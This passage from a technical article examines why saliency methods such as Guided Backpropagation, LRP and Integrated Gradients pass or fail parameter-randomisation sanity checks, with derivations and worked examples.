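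Negative entries can prevent the convergence. With

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^4 = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 0 \\ 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix},$$

the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) come out as (−4, 0) and (0, −4), still at right angles. The true gradient is also a product of matrices, but they contain negative weights, which is why Sixt and colleagues say that it doesn't converge.

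The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit, provided the limit has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. A real network has finitely many layers, so the theorem can't show how far a given method converges in practice. Sixt and colleagues measured this by starting the backward pass with two unrelated random signals and computing the cosine similarity of the results at each layer. They used five random signals for each of 200 images. Even in a six-layer network, the positive-only version of LRP brought the typical similarity above 0.999999.

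In a photo of a cat and a dog, the positive-only LRP map for "Persian cat" was almost identical to the one for "King Charles spaniel". Most test photos contain a single object, which may be why people took so long to notice the problem.

### What the theory covers

Sixt and colleagues tested more methods than their theorem covers. Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation use the positive-only rule, so the theorem applies to them directly. Another version of LRP multiplies positive contributions by 2 and subtracts the negative ones. It still converged even though its matrices have negative entries, so negative entries don't always prevent convergence.

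| Method | Does the map depend on the upper layers? | Basis for the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive-only LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation | Hardly | Rank-one theorem and measurements |
| PatternAttribution | Hardly | Partial argument and measurements |
| LRP with positive contributions doubled | Hardly | Measurements only |
| Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet | Hardly | Image-recovery analysis |
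| RectGrad | Hardly | Measurements in 2020, a theory in 2025 |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Positive and negative signals mix |
| Gradient, LRP with the ε-rule | Yes | Both use the true gradient |

PatternAttribution multiplies the network's weights by patterns estimated from the data. Sixt and colleagues couldn't prove that it must converge, and their partial argument relies on a single set of patterns. DeconvNet is an older relative of Guided Backpropagation that discards negative signals without checking which ReLUs were active. RectGrad keeps only the largest signals. DeconvNet, RectGrad and Guided Backpropagation all apply a threshold in the backward pass, so it isn't a plain product of matrices and the rank-one theorem doesn't apply.

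DeepLIFT keeps separate totals for positive and negative contributions, but signals can cross from one to the other. For example, a negative signal that passes through a negative weight adds to the positive total. Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange by using only positive weights for the positive total and only negative weights for the negative total. The modified version converged, as they had predicted from their theory. This is the most convincing evidence for their account, because they changed only the feature that they thought prevented convergence.

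A partial repair may not help much. Some users apply the ε-rule to the dense layers and a positive-weighted rule to the convolutional layers below. When Sixt and colleagues tested this combination on VGG-16, randomising the weights changed the maps, but mostly by making some regions brighter or darker. The details within each region stayed the same. A user who saw this change might conclude that the method now passes the randomisation test, although the convolutional layers still lose most of the signal.

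Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, think one explanation can cover Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad, positive-only LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition. During the backward pass, all four remove terms that would make the signal less similar to the layer's activations. A signal that resembles one layer's activations helps the next signal resemble those of the layer below, and so on down to the pixels. On VGG-16, the maps became more similar to the image as Zheng and colleagues switched more layers from the true gradient to one of these rules. The similarity was higher with random weights than with trained ones, as Nie and colleagues' analysis would suggest.

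Zheng and colleagues' theory requires random weights that favour no direction, but these needn't follow a bell curve. They also tested the case without such weights by setting most of the weights to zero. In the linear layer they kept 0.25% of the inputs, and in the convolutional layers they kept only the first row and column of each filter. The maps lost much of their content. They argue that the rank-one theory can't explain this, because it predicts that changing the top layers never affects the map.

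The experiment shows that a map can survive random weights but not every kind of damage. It seems weaker as an argument against Sixt and colleagues, who had already found that convergence in convolutional layers is partly local. If most of the connections are gone, many regions may receive no signal and go dark, even if the pattern within each region is fixed. The newer theory has the advantage of also covering Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad. Strong activations that persist after randomisation may also help keep the maps similar.

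### Why edges appear without training

The next explanation concerns the network itself. Adebayo and colleagues derived the gradient of a very small convolutional network to show why its saliency maps contain edges. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a grey image $x$, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results:

$$F(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

Here $(w * x)_{ij}$ is the filter's output at row $i$ and column $j$. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it is off. A pixel affects only the nine outputs in the 3 × 3 square around it, and it enters each of them with one of the filter's nine weights. An output contributes to the gradient only if its ReLU is on, so

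$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}.$$

The gradient in this formula depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are on, not directly on the pixel's brightness. In a uniform region they are all on or all off, so the gradient is either the sum of the nine weights or zero. Near an edge, some can be on and others off, so the gradient is the sum of only some of the weights.

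A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Let the filter's output be the pixel's own value, plus twice its left neighbour, minus twice its right neighbour. The row has a brightness of 1 up to pixel 4 and 5 from there on:

| Pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | −7 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| ReLU | on | on | off | off | on | on |
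| Gradient | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 in both the dark and bright regions and differs only around the edge. Pixel 4, for example, enters the outputs at pixels 3, 4 and 5 with weights of −2, 1 and 2. Only the ReLU at pixel 3 is on, so the gradient at pixel 4 is −2.

I chose these weights by hand, but random ones often have the same effect. Reversing the sign of all three weights makes the gradient 0 in both flat regions and −2, −3, 1 and 2 around the edge. The numbers change with the filter, but the edge stays in the same place. The edge appears in the gradient only if it is strong enough to switch a ReLU. If the brightness rises only from 4 to 5, every ReLU stays on with the original filter, and the gradient is 1 everywhere.

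This explains the small network well, but it doesn't apply to every method on a large one. Each filter output in the example has a weight of +1 in the total, so no negative signal reaches a ReLU on the way back, and Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient give identical maps. In a large random network the upper weights have both signs, and the plain gradient looks like noise, as Nie and colleagues predict. The derivation is therefore more useful for understanding Guided Backpropagation than the gradient, which passed the 2018 test. Adebayo and colleagues say only that something similar may happen when convolutional layers are stacked.

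Nie and colleagues provide better evidence that the architecture matters. They compared a random convolutional network with 256 filters to a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Guided Backpropagation recovered a photo of a cat from the convolutional network but produced noise from the fully connected one. With a smaller copy of the photo and 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network still did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters. The image-recovery argument relies on averaging over filters, and filters with fewer weights require fewer filters for a good average. For 3 × 3 colour filters, which have 27 weights, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error small.

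In an earlier workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues conjectured that low-level features dominate the maps and that the architecture strongly influences what the lower layers represent. In the longer paper, they add that untrained networks can be surprisingly capable. Researchers have fitted randomly initialised networks to a single image and used them to remove noise or fill in missing parts.

### How multiplying by the input puts the image on the map

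The image-recovery and rank-one results don't apply to IG and Gradient × Input, because both methods use the true gradient. In their last step, IG multiplies by $x - x'$ and Gradient × Input multiplies by $x$. With a black baseline, both factors are the image itself, which stays the same however many weights the test randomises.

Adebayo and colleagues isolated this step by leaving out the network. They multiplied ImageNet photos, pixel by pixel, by each of two random vectors $u$ and $v$ in place of gradients. They compared the two products and found that the input dominated both, even when the random vectors changed drastically. They concluded that methods of this kind could mostly return the input whenever the gradients look noisy.

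The effect depends on whether the maps keep their signs. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, then for a pixel $x_i$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i u_i)(x_i v_i)\big] = x_i^2\, \mathbb{E}[u_i]\, \mathbb{E}[v_i] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\,|x_i u_i|\,|x_i v_i|\,\big] = x_i^2\, \mathbb{E}|u_i|\, \mathbb{E}|v_i|.$$

In the signed maps, agreements and disagreements in sign cancel out, however bright the pixel is. Taking absolute values removes this cancellation, and a bright pixel tends to get a large value in the maps from both the trained and the randomised network.

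Suppose half the pixels in a large image have a brightness of 10 and the other half have a brightness of 1, and we multiply each by a random number whose size is between ½ and 1 and whose sign is random. In an unsigned map, the bright pixels end up between 5 and 10 and the dim ones between ½ and 1, so every bright pixel outranks every dim one. Within each half, the order is random. Two such maps made with independent random numbers have a rank correlation of about 0.75. If the maps keep their signs, a bright pixel is as likely to rank near the bottom as near the top, and the correlation is about 0.

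IG and Gradient × Input showed this pattern on Inception v3, where the signed correlation fell to about zero while the bird stayed visible. Pixels equal to the baseline can raise the unsigned correlation further, since they are zero in every map. But the experiment used random vectors in place of gradients, and real gradients at neighbouring pixels are related. It therefore shows what multiplication can do by itself, but not how much of a particular IG map it accounts for.

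The same effect appears in the linear model, whose gradient is the weight vector $w$. Random weights turn the gradient map into white noise and the IG map into a noisy version of $x - x'$. The stray factor of ½ in the 2018 derivation doesn't affect this argument, because halving every attribution leaves the rescaled map unchanged.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran the cascading test on an Inception model, using IG with and without the multiplication by $x - x'$. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third stage onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half what it was with the multiplication. The signed rank correlation fell to near zero at the first stage in both versions. The multiplication therefore seems to account for a large part of the visual similarity,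 though perhaps not all of it, since the SSIM didn't drop to zero. However, the experiment covered only ten images.

The effect almost disappeared for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested IG on BERT, a language model, after training it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Once they randomised the weights, the typical cosine similarity between the new attributions and the originals was about zero, with or without the multiplication. IG gives an attribution to every number in a word's embedding, and users add these up to get one attribution per word, so positive and negative values cancel within each word. An embedding also has no visible shape like the outline of a bird.

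For images, Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the maps with and without the multiplication. This is a useful check, but the map without the multiplication no longer satisfies completeness. For a linear model it shows only the weights, so it would rank the two investments in the earlier example in the opposite order from IG.

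## Did Integrated Gradients fail, and what did its baseline have to do with it?

Whether IG failed depends on how one compares the maps. If the attributions keep their signs, the rank correlation between a trained network's map and a randomised network's map is about zero. Without signs, the correlation on MNIST digits stays close to 1, but most of that correlation comes from the black baseline and would appear with any network.

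### The workshop paper and the reply

The dispute began with the 2018 workshop paper in which Adebayo and colleagues judged the maps by rank correlation alone. They ranked the pixels by the absolute value of their attributions, and for IG on MNIST the correlation stayed near 1 as the randomisation went on.

Two of IG's inventors replied in June 2018 with *A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018). They discussed only IG and MNIST, though they suspected that the same problems affected other methods and datasets. They traced the result to two choices in the workshop paper, which ignored the signs of the attributions and counted pixels to which IG must give an attribution of zero.

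Integrated Gradients assigns zero to every pixel that matches the baseline. The workshop paper used a black baseline, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so the maps for any two networks are identical over about four fifths of the image, whatever the networks' weights.

### How much shared zeros raise the correlation

To calculate the size of this effect, we assume that a share $p$ of the features is zero in both unsigned maps, and that the other attributions are positive and unrelated between the maps. We rank the features from smallest to largest and divide each rank by the number of features, so the ranks run from 0 to 1 and average ½. Tied features share their average rank, so every zero gets a rank of $p/2$. The other ranks are spread evenly from $p$ to 1.

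With ties, the Spearman correlation is the covariance of the two sets of ranks divided by their variance. In both maps, the zeros lie $(1-p)/2$ below the average and the other features lie, on average, $p/2$ above it. The covariance is therefore

$$p\left(\frac{1-p}{2}\right)^2 + (1-p)\left(\frac{p}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{4}.$$

The variance contains the same term plus the spread of the non-zero ranks, $(1-p)^3/12$. Dividing one by the other gives

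$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2} = \frac{3p}{1 + p + p^2}.$$

If half the features are zero in both maps, the correlation is 0.86. If 80% are zero, as in MNIST, it is 0.98, even though the remaining attributions are unrelated.

Sundararajan and Taly found the same thing by simulation. They took pairs of random positive vectors with 784 entries, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and set a growing number of entries to zero at the same positions in both. The correlation between the two vectors was above 0.8 when half the entries were zero, and it approached 1 as the number of zeros increased.

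At 80% shared zeros, the measure can barely move. If the non-zero pixels have a rank correlation of $r$ among themselves, the total is

$$\rho = \frac{3p + r(1-p)^2}{1 + p + p^2}.$$

Even if the two maps rank the digit's own pixels in opposite orders ($r = -1$), the total correlation is still 0.97. So the workshop paper's high correlation for IG on MNIST is almost no evidence about whether IG depends on the weights.

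The zeros raise the rank correlation much less when the maps keep their signs, because they then rank between the negative and positive attributions. If the random network's map has as many negative attributions as positive ones, the zeros have the average rank and add nothing to the covariance. This fits Sundararajan and Taly's results on 50 randomly chosen MNIST images, where the correlation between signed maps fell to 0 as they randomised the network, even though they included every black pixel.

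### Why the correlation stops at 0.4

Sundararajan and Taly also removed the black pixels and ignored the signs of the attributions. The correlation then dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomised, but levelled off at about 0.4.

They attribute this floor to the factor $x - x'$ in the IG formula, which with a black baseline is the image itself. To check, they multiplied MNIST images by random vectors instead of gradients and compared the unsigned results on the non-zero pixels. The average correlation was 0.424 (99% confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437). This comparison therefore gives a correlation of about 0.4 when the two networks' gradients are unrelated.

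Logarithms show why the factor sets a floor. They don't change the order of the pixels, and they turn the product into a sum:

$$\log|(x_i - x'_i)\,u_i| = \log|x_i - x'_i| + \log|u_i|.$$

Here $u_i$ is the average gradient for pixel $i$. The first term is the same for both networks, while the second is different and, after randomisation, roughly unrelated. If the two terms vary independently across pixels, the correlation between the two maps' logarithms is the first term's share of the total variance:

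$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\log|x - x'|)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log|x - x'|) + \mathrm{Var}(\log|u|)}.$$

The rank correlation isn't identical to this, but it behaves the same way. If every pixel of a digit were equally bright, the first term wouldn't vary and the floor would be zero. Real MNIST strokes have bright centres and fainter edges, so the centres tend to get larger attributions from any network.

### The same gradients with three baselines

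The baseline appears in both explanations, so changing it should change the test result. Take an idealised digit in which 80% of the pixels are pure black and 20% are pure white. Suppose that the average gradients of the trained and random networks are unrelated, with random signs and the same typical size at every pixel. The formula for shared zeros then gives these rank correlations:

| Baseline | Size of $x - x'$ | Unsigned correlation | Signed correlation |
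| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0 on the background, 1 on the digit | 0.98 | 0 |
| White | 1 on the background, 0 on the digit | 0.48 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | ½ everywhere | 0 | 0 |

The gradients are equally unrelated in all three rows, but someone using the unsigned correlation would fail IG with the black baseline and pass it with the grey one. On real digits, the grey baseline wouldn't reduce the correlation to zero, because strokes have grey edges and gradients are typically larger in some parts of an image than in others. Still, most of the workshop paper's MNIST result for IG seems to come from the choice of a black baseline.

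### The conference paper and what people see

The later conference paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports both signed and unsigned rank correlations, and it confirms the reply's result for signed maps. The workshop paper had treated IG as insensitive to the weights, whereas the conference paper's criticism is that a person looking at IG's maps can't tell a trained network from a random one.

This complaint is harder to answer. Sundararajan and Taly think the missing signs explain these pictures too, and recommend showing positive and negative attributions in separate colour channels. In their own pictures, parts of an "8" change from positive to negative as the randomisation proceeds. The trained network's map highlights whole strokes, while the random networks' maps look broken up.

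They also point out that rescaling each map for display hides its total. This total, the score for the digit minus the score for the black image, approached 0 as they randomised more layers. This argument is weaker than it looks, because they drew the new weights from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a network with such small weights gives scores near zero for any image. Larger random weights could have produced a large total.

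For photos, keeping the signs doesn't fully solve the problem. In the conference paper, Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM and HOG on signed maps, and both still detected the similarity between IG's maps. HOG may do so because the software they used treats a change from dark to light the same as one from light to dark, so a region that flips from positive to negative keeps its outline. Human viewers may react similarly, since a bird drawn in blue is as easy to recognise as one drawn in red.

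Sundararajan and Taly write that they haven't shown methods like IG to be trustworthy, only that the workshop paper doesn't seem to show that they are untrustworthy. They also agree that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, and that nobody yet knows how viewers interpret the difference between a trained network's map and a random one's. Unsigned pictures are also common, as in the Distill article on baselines, so the version of IG that does badly is one that people use.

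Later papers sometimes simplify the outcome. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, write that the 2018 tests used unsigned attributions and that IG passes once the signs are kept. IG does pass with signs kept when similarity is measured by rank correlation. The workshop paper did use unsigned attributions, but the conference paper reported results for both signed and unsigned ones.

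IG probably passes the randomisation tests when its attributions are signed, as the plain gradient does, but fails when they are unsigned. A user who sees only an unsigned map of a digit on a black background can't tell whether the network learned anything.

### Photos, text and weather

Shared zeros can't explain much of the similarity on photos, because few pixels in a photo match the baseline exactly. If 1% of the pixels match, the formula gives a correlation of 0.03, and if 10% match, it gives 0.27. Multiplying by $x - x'$ is the more likely cause of the similarity on photos.

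*Playing the network backward* gives figures for 565 ImageNet photos after randomising all the convolutional and linear layers of three networks. (ViT-B/16 is a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches.)

| Network | Unsigned rank correlation, IG | Unsigned rank correlation, gradient | HOG, IG | HOG, gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
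| ResNet-50 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

Even when signs are ignored, IG loses most of its original pixel ranking on photos after randomisation, and the correlations are far below those on MNIST. IG still keeps more of its ranking than the plain gradient does on every network. Multiplying by the difference between the input and the baseline would be expected to have this effect, though IG also differs from the plain gradient in averaging gradients along a line between the two. On ResNet-50, the gradient map keeps some similarity to the original, perhaps because the normalisation layers kept their trained values.

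Two maps can have a low correlation overall but agree more on their highest-scoring areas. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) fully randomised a vision transformer and compared IG's maps from before and after in 28 cases. The rank correlation was 0.086, but the top tenths of the two maps overlapped by 22.5%, against about 10% by chance. This overlap matters because viewers mostly notice the brightest areas of a map. The paper calls IG the most clearly parameter-sensitive method on all four of its measures, but its table supports this for only two. By rank correlation and overlap, several other methods changed more.

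Kokhlikyan and colleagues' test on photos also points to the multiplication. They ran IG with and without it on an MNIST network trained on shuffled labels, and IG's maps still showed the digit with the multiplication but looked random without it. In the parameter test, the maps of DeepLIFT and other methods that normally include the multiplication also changed once the researchers removed it, so the visible digit or bird isn't a problem specific to IG.

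Kokhlikyan and colleagues' results also raise the possibility that IG's map changes partly because the calculation becomes less accurate. They measured infidelity, which compares the attributions with the actual change in output when the input changes. On Inception, infidelity rose from 2.8 for the trained network to more than 1,200 at the second stage of randomisation and more than 12 million at the third. They think random weights make the network's output rougher, so a sum over a limited number of steps approximates the integral less well. Some of the rise may reflect larger outputs.

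However, numerical error is unlikely to be the main reason the signed correlation falls. The correlation had already dropped to near zero at the first stage, when only the final layer was random and the infidelity was lower than in the trained network.

The multiplication hardly mattered in Kokhlikyan and colleagues' text experiments. The typical rank correlation there was also close to zero, although it varied more than on images. Training BERT on shuffled labels gave visibly different explanations too. An unsigned, pixel-by-pixel map of an image, computed with a black baseline, is therefore close to the worst case for IG.

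A test on weather data supports this. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) applied IG to a network that forecasts the weather six hours ahead, using the long-term average of each weather variable as the baseline. They randomised all the weights five times with different seeds. IG's map for the trained network was always less similar to the random networks' maps than those maps were to each other. The maps also had almost no spatial correlation with the input.

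Lucatelli and colleagues used ordinary (Pearson) correlation because they expected the many near-zero values in the map to inflate a rank correlation, as the black pixels did on MNIST. Most values are near zero because each forecast depends mainly on nearby conditions. They concluded that IG does fairly well here, despite its poor reputation under randomisation tests.

### Can a better baseline make IG pass?

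In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) argue that attribution maps barely change when the network is randomised because the baselines used have the same value in every pixel. They propose replacing these baselines with a realistic image of another class that is as close as possible to the input. For instance, to explain why a digit is a 0 and not a 6, they would use as the baseline a 6 that keeps the C-shaped part both digits share, but erases the top right of the 0 and completes the lower loop. The map then concentrates on the strokes that distinguish the two digits.

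They produce these images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains an image generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real images. For an input $x$ and a target class $t$, they want the baseline $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert - \log R(x') - \log S_t(x').$$

$R(x')$ is the probability that the image is realistic, and $S_t(x')$ is the probability that the classifier being explained gives to class $t$. The first term keeps the baseline close to the input, the second makes it look real, and the third makes the classifier assign it to the target class. In practice, they train one generator for all inputs, which takes about five hours for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos.

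Shih and colleagues then ran the cascading test on an MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and an output layer. They replaced the weights with random numbers scaled to the same overall size:

| Baseline | What happened to IG's map |
| --- | --- |
| All zeros | The digit stayed visible |
| Expected gradients (images of the target class) | The map changed more, but the digit stayed roughly visible |
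| GAN using the classifier being explained | Both the baseline and the map changed |
| GAN trained without that classifier | Neither the baseline nor the map changed much |

They conclude that only the methods with their GAN baselines pass. They base this on example pictures and report no similarity measure for the test. The pictures use blue for positive attributions and red for negative ones, so a visible digit doesn't mean the signs stayed the same.

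The last row of the table casts doubt on their diagnosis. A GAN trained without the classifier also produces realistic, non-uniform baselines of the target class, and Shih and colleagues found that these resembled their own. Yet the maps still survived randomisation. The result seems to depend on whether the baseline changes with the network. The classifier guides their GAN, so randomising the classifier changes the baseline and therefore the factor $x - x'$. A fixed baseline, whether plain black or a convincing 6, leaves that factor unchanged.

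Shih and colleagues regard the baseline's dependence on the classifier as an advantage, because an explanation of a classifier should be specific to it. That is reasonable, and it is clearer what a map explains with their baselines than with a black one. But this dependence makes a pass on the randomisation test hard to interpret. The map could change mainly because the baseline changed, even if the gradients contributed little. A user who picked an arbitrary new photo as the baseline after each randomisation would also get a different map every time. A more informative test would keep the trained network's GAN baseline and randomise only the network that supplies the gradients.

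Other measurements don't consistently favour the baseline that passed the randomisation test. An appendix to *GANMEX* reports how well each pixel's attribution matches the effect of changing that pixel alone. On MNIST, expected gradients scored 0.41, against 0.28 for IG with the GAN baseline and 0.18 with zeros. On a test that inverts the 100 highest-ranked pixels, the GAN baseline came first with 1.42, ahead of expected gradients with 1.26 and zeros with 0.61. Zeros did worst on both, which is a good reason to avoid them on MNIST regardless of the randomisation test.

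## How much can the randomisation test itself be trusted?

The parameter randomisation test can fail a good method, because the correct map may be the same for a trained network and a random one. It can also pass a useless method, because a map of pure noise changes every time. Critics have found examples of both errors, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two repaired versions of the test.

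### When the two maps ought to match

An MNIST image shows only a digit on a black background. A correct saliency map of a network trained to read digits should highlight the digit. But a random network also responds mainly to the digit, because the image contains nothing else, so a correct map of that network should highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that in such cases similar maps from the two networks are no evidence against the saliency method. They suspect that ImageNet has the same problem, because its photos tend to show one centred object.

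They set out the argument as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The image and the model (trained or random) both affect the saliency map. The task affects the model, because the trained network learned from it, and it also affects the image, because the test images come from the same task. The model and the map are therefore linked by a side route that runs from the model back to the task, and from there through the image to the map. The standard way to close such a route is to measure the model's effect separately for each task and then average:

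$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

$S(x; M_t)$ is the saliency map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ is the map for a random network. The last factor is the probability that an image like $x$ belongs to task $t$. If the only task is ordinary classification, this is the 2018 test.

Yona and Greenfeld call the problem confounding, which seems too strong. Adebayo and colleagues kept the image fixed and changed only the weights, so they did measure how the weights affect MNIST maps. They couldn't know whether the result holds for other tasks, which is what Yona and Greenfeld tested.

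Their simplest task uses MNIST digits, half of them with the bottom half deleted. A network learns to tell the damaged digits from the whole ones perfectly. For a whole digit, Guided Backpropagation gives clearly different maps for this network and for a random one. In the 2018 test, which used the ordinary digit task, the maps for trained and random networks were similar.

In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation each highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. The maps for a random network looked different from those for either trained network.

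For photos, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side in random order. One showed an acorn, an espresso, a banana, an ice cream or a gondola, and its class was the pair's label. The other was an irrelevant picture from one of five other classes, such as baboons and payphones. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 0.77; guessing among the five labels would give 0.2. In the example they show, both methods highlight only the espresso. A random ResNet18 and one without the fine-tuning give maps that cover both pictures.

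Guided Backpropagation therefore passes the test on these tasks, and its maps aren't independent of the model. But the corrected 2018 result already implied this, since it showed that the maps depend on the lower layers. Yona and Greenfeld compare a trained network with one that is random throughout, so the lower layers could account for the whole difference. Randomising only the top layers of the network that recognises the espresso would be more informative. If the map still showed only the espresso, the original criticism of Guided Backpropagation would stand. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye and didn't report a similarity measure.

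*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* constructs an example in which expected gradients, with the training data as baselines, gives the same map for a trained network and a random one. Noise is scattered over each MNIST image, and the brightness of the noise reveals the digit. The network trained on these images is over 99% accurate, while the random one does no better than guessing. Someone who ran the randomisation test on these images would reject the method, although its map of the trained network is correct.

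The example shows that a failure on a single task isn't conclusive. It is little help in estimating how often this happens, because the images were altered specifically to make the maps agree. The maps are also displayed as absolute values. There is no reason to expect a random network to treat the noise as evidence for the correct digit, so the maps might differ if they kept their signs. It is therefore better to run the test on several tasks, including some whose images contain things that the trained network should ignore.

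### Why noise scores well

The way SSIM is calculated explains how a useless map can pass. For a small patch of map $A$ and the same patch of map $B$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{C_1 + 2\bar A \bar B}{C_1 + \bar A^2 + \bar B^2} \cdot \frac{C_2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)}{C_2 + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}.$$

Here $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are the average values in the two patches, $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance within a patch, $\mathrm{Cov}$ is their covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the second factor is $C_2/(C_2 + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B))$, which is close to zero unless both patches are nearly uniform. Binder and colleagues prove that, for given patch averages, no maps with a covariance of zero or more have a lower expected SSIM than unrelated ones. A low SSIM is a good result in this test, so a map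 of random numbers gets about the best score possible.

Noise can also improve a real method's result on the test. Suppose a method's maps before and after randomisation have the same average, a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. With $C_2 = 0.01$, their SSIM is $1.61/2.01 = 0.80$, and the method does badly. Adding independent noise with a variance of 3 to each map leaves the covariance at 0.8 but raises each variance to 4, so the SSIM drops to $1.61/8.01 = 0.20$. The method appears to depend much more on the weights, although only the noise has changed.

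This matters because the gradients of deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise. Binder and colleagues think this helps explain why the plain gradient and Gradient × Input do so well in the test, and to a lesser degree IG and SmoothGrad, which average over many gradients. Changing the measure doesn't solve the problem, because unrelated maps have a rank correlation of zero, which is also an excellent score. When each map is scaled to a mean square of 1, the average squared difference between unrelated maps that average zero is 2. Binder and colleagues found values close to 2 for the gradient and IG.

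Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, saw the same effect in a related test on satellite images. The test uses SSIM to compare a method's maps for two different classes and gives a high score if they differ. On all three datasets, maps of random numbers scored higher than all five real methods, with an average of 0.97 out of 1.

Noise makes maps less alike, so it can explain why a method passes the randomisation test. It can't explain why Guided Backpropagation fails, because Adebayo et al. and Sixt et al. found that its maps stayed highly similar after randomisation. The objection therefore weakens the case for the plain gradient more than the case against Guided Backpropagation.

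The control in Lucatelli and colleagues' weather experiment can detect a method whose maps are pure noise. IG passed because the random networks' maps resembled each other more than they resembled the trained network's map. A generator of random maps would fail, because the similarity between any two of its maps would be near zero. Gradient × Input did about as well as IG, both on 50 randomly chosen forecasts and on the 50 with the largest errors. But the control can't distinguish a faithful method from noise if that method gives unrelated maps for different random networks, since all the similarities would again be near zero.

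Other measures, such as cosine similarity, have the opposite weakness and make maps look too similar. The attributions (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the features in opposite orders. *qZACH-ViT* reports a real case for the explanations built into its own network. After full randomisation, their cosine similarity with the originals was 0.963, but their rank correlation was −0.163 and their brightest tenths overlapped about as much as expected by chance. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which randomised the last three layers of VGG-16, only SSIM registered the change in some of the maps, at about 0.45–0.56. A pass or failure on a single measure may therefore reflect a property of that measure.

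### The disagreement with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues began with a contradiction between two kinds of test. They ran the cascading test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 with 1,000 ImageNet photos. They then ran an occlusion test on the same networks, blurring the 30 regions with the highest average attributions one after another. If a map is good, blurring these regions should make the network's confidence fall quickly.

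The methods ranked in largely the opposite order in the randomisation and occlusion tests. Guided Backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and IG in the randomisation test, but it and several versions of LRP clearly beat all three in the occlusion test.

Binder and colleagues take this as evidence against ranking methods by the randomisation test. However, occlusion results depend on the fill value, and blurring changes edges and textures more than smooth areas. Guided Backpropagation's maps outline edges, so they highlight the regions that blurring changes most. An edge detector might also do well, even though it doesn't use the network. Binder and colleagues accept that occlusion tests are imperfect, partly because results vary with how the image is modified.

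The two results are also compatible. Most ImageNet photos show a single object, so a method can find the pixels that matter without reflecting how the upper layers choose between classes. Its maps would do well in an occlusion test and badly in a test that randomises the upper layers. They could show a user where the object is, but not why the network called it a junco rather than another bird.

### What survives when the top layers are random

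Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same under the test, because randomising a network from the top leaves some of its behaviour intact. They write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and $g$ is the random layers above. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful method must give it zero attribution both before and after randomisation.

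They illustrate this with VGG-16, keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomising the rest with five different seeds. In the LRP maps from before and after randomisation, smooth areas such as a lake surface and grass were unimportant, while faces and the outline of a fish stood out. Much of the same pattern was already there when they explained only the activity of the twelfth layer, without the layers above it.

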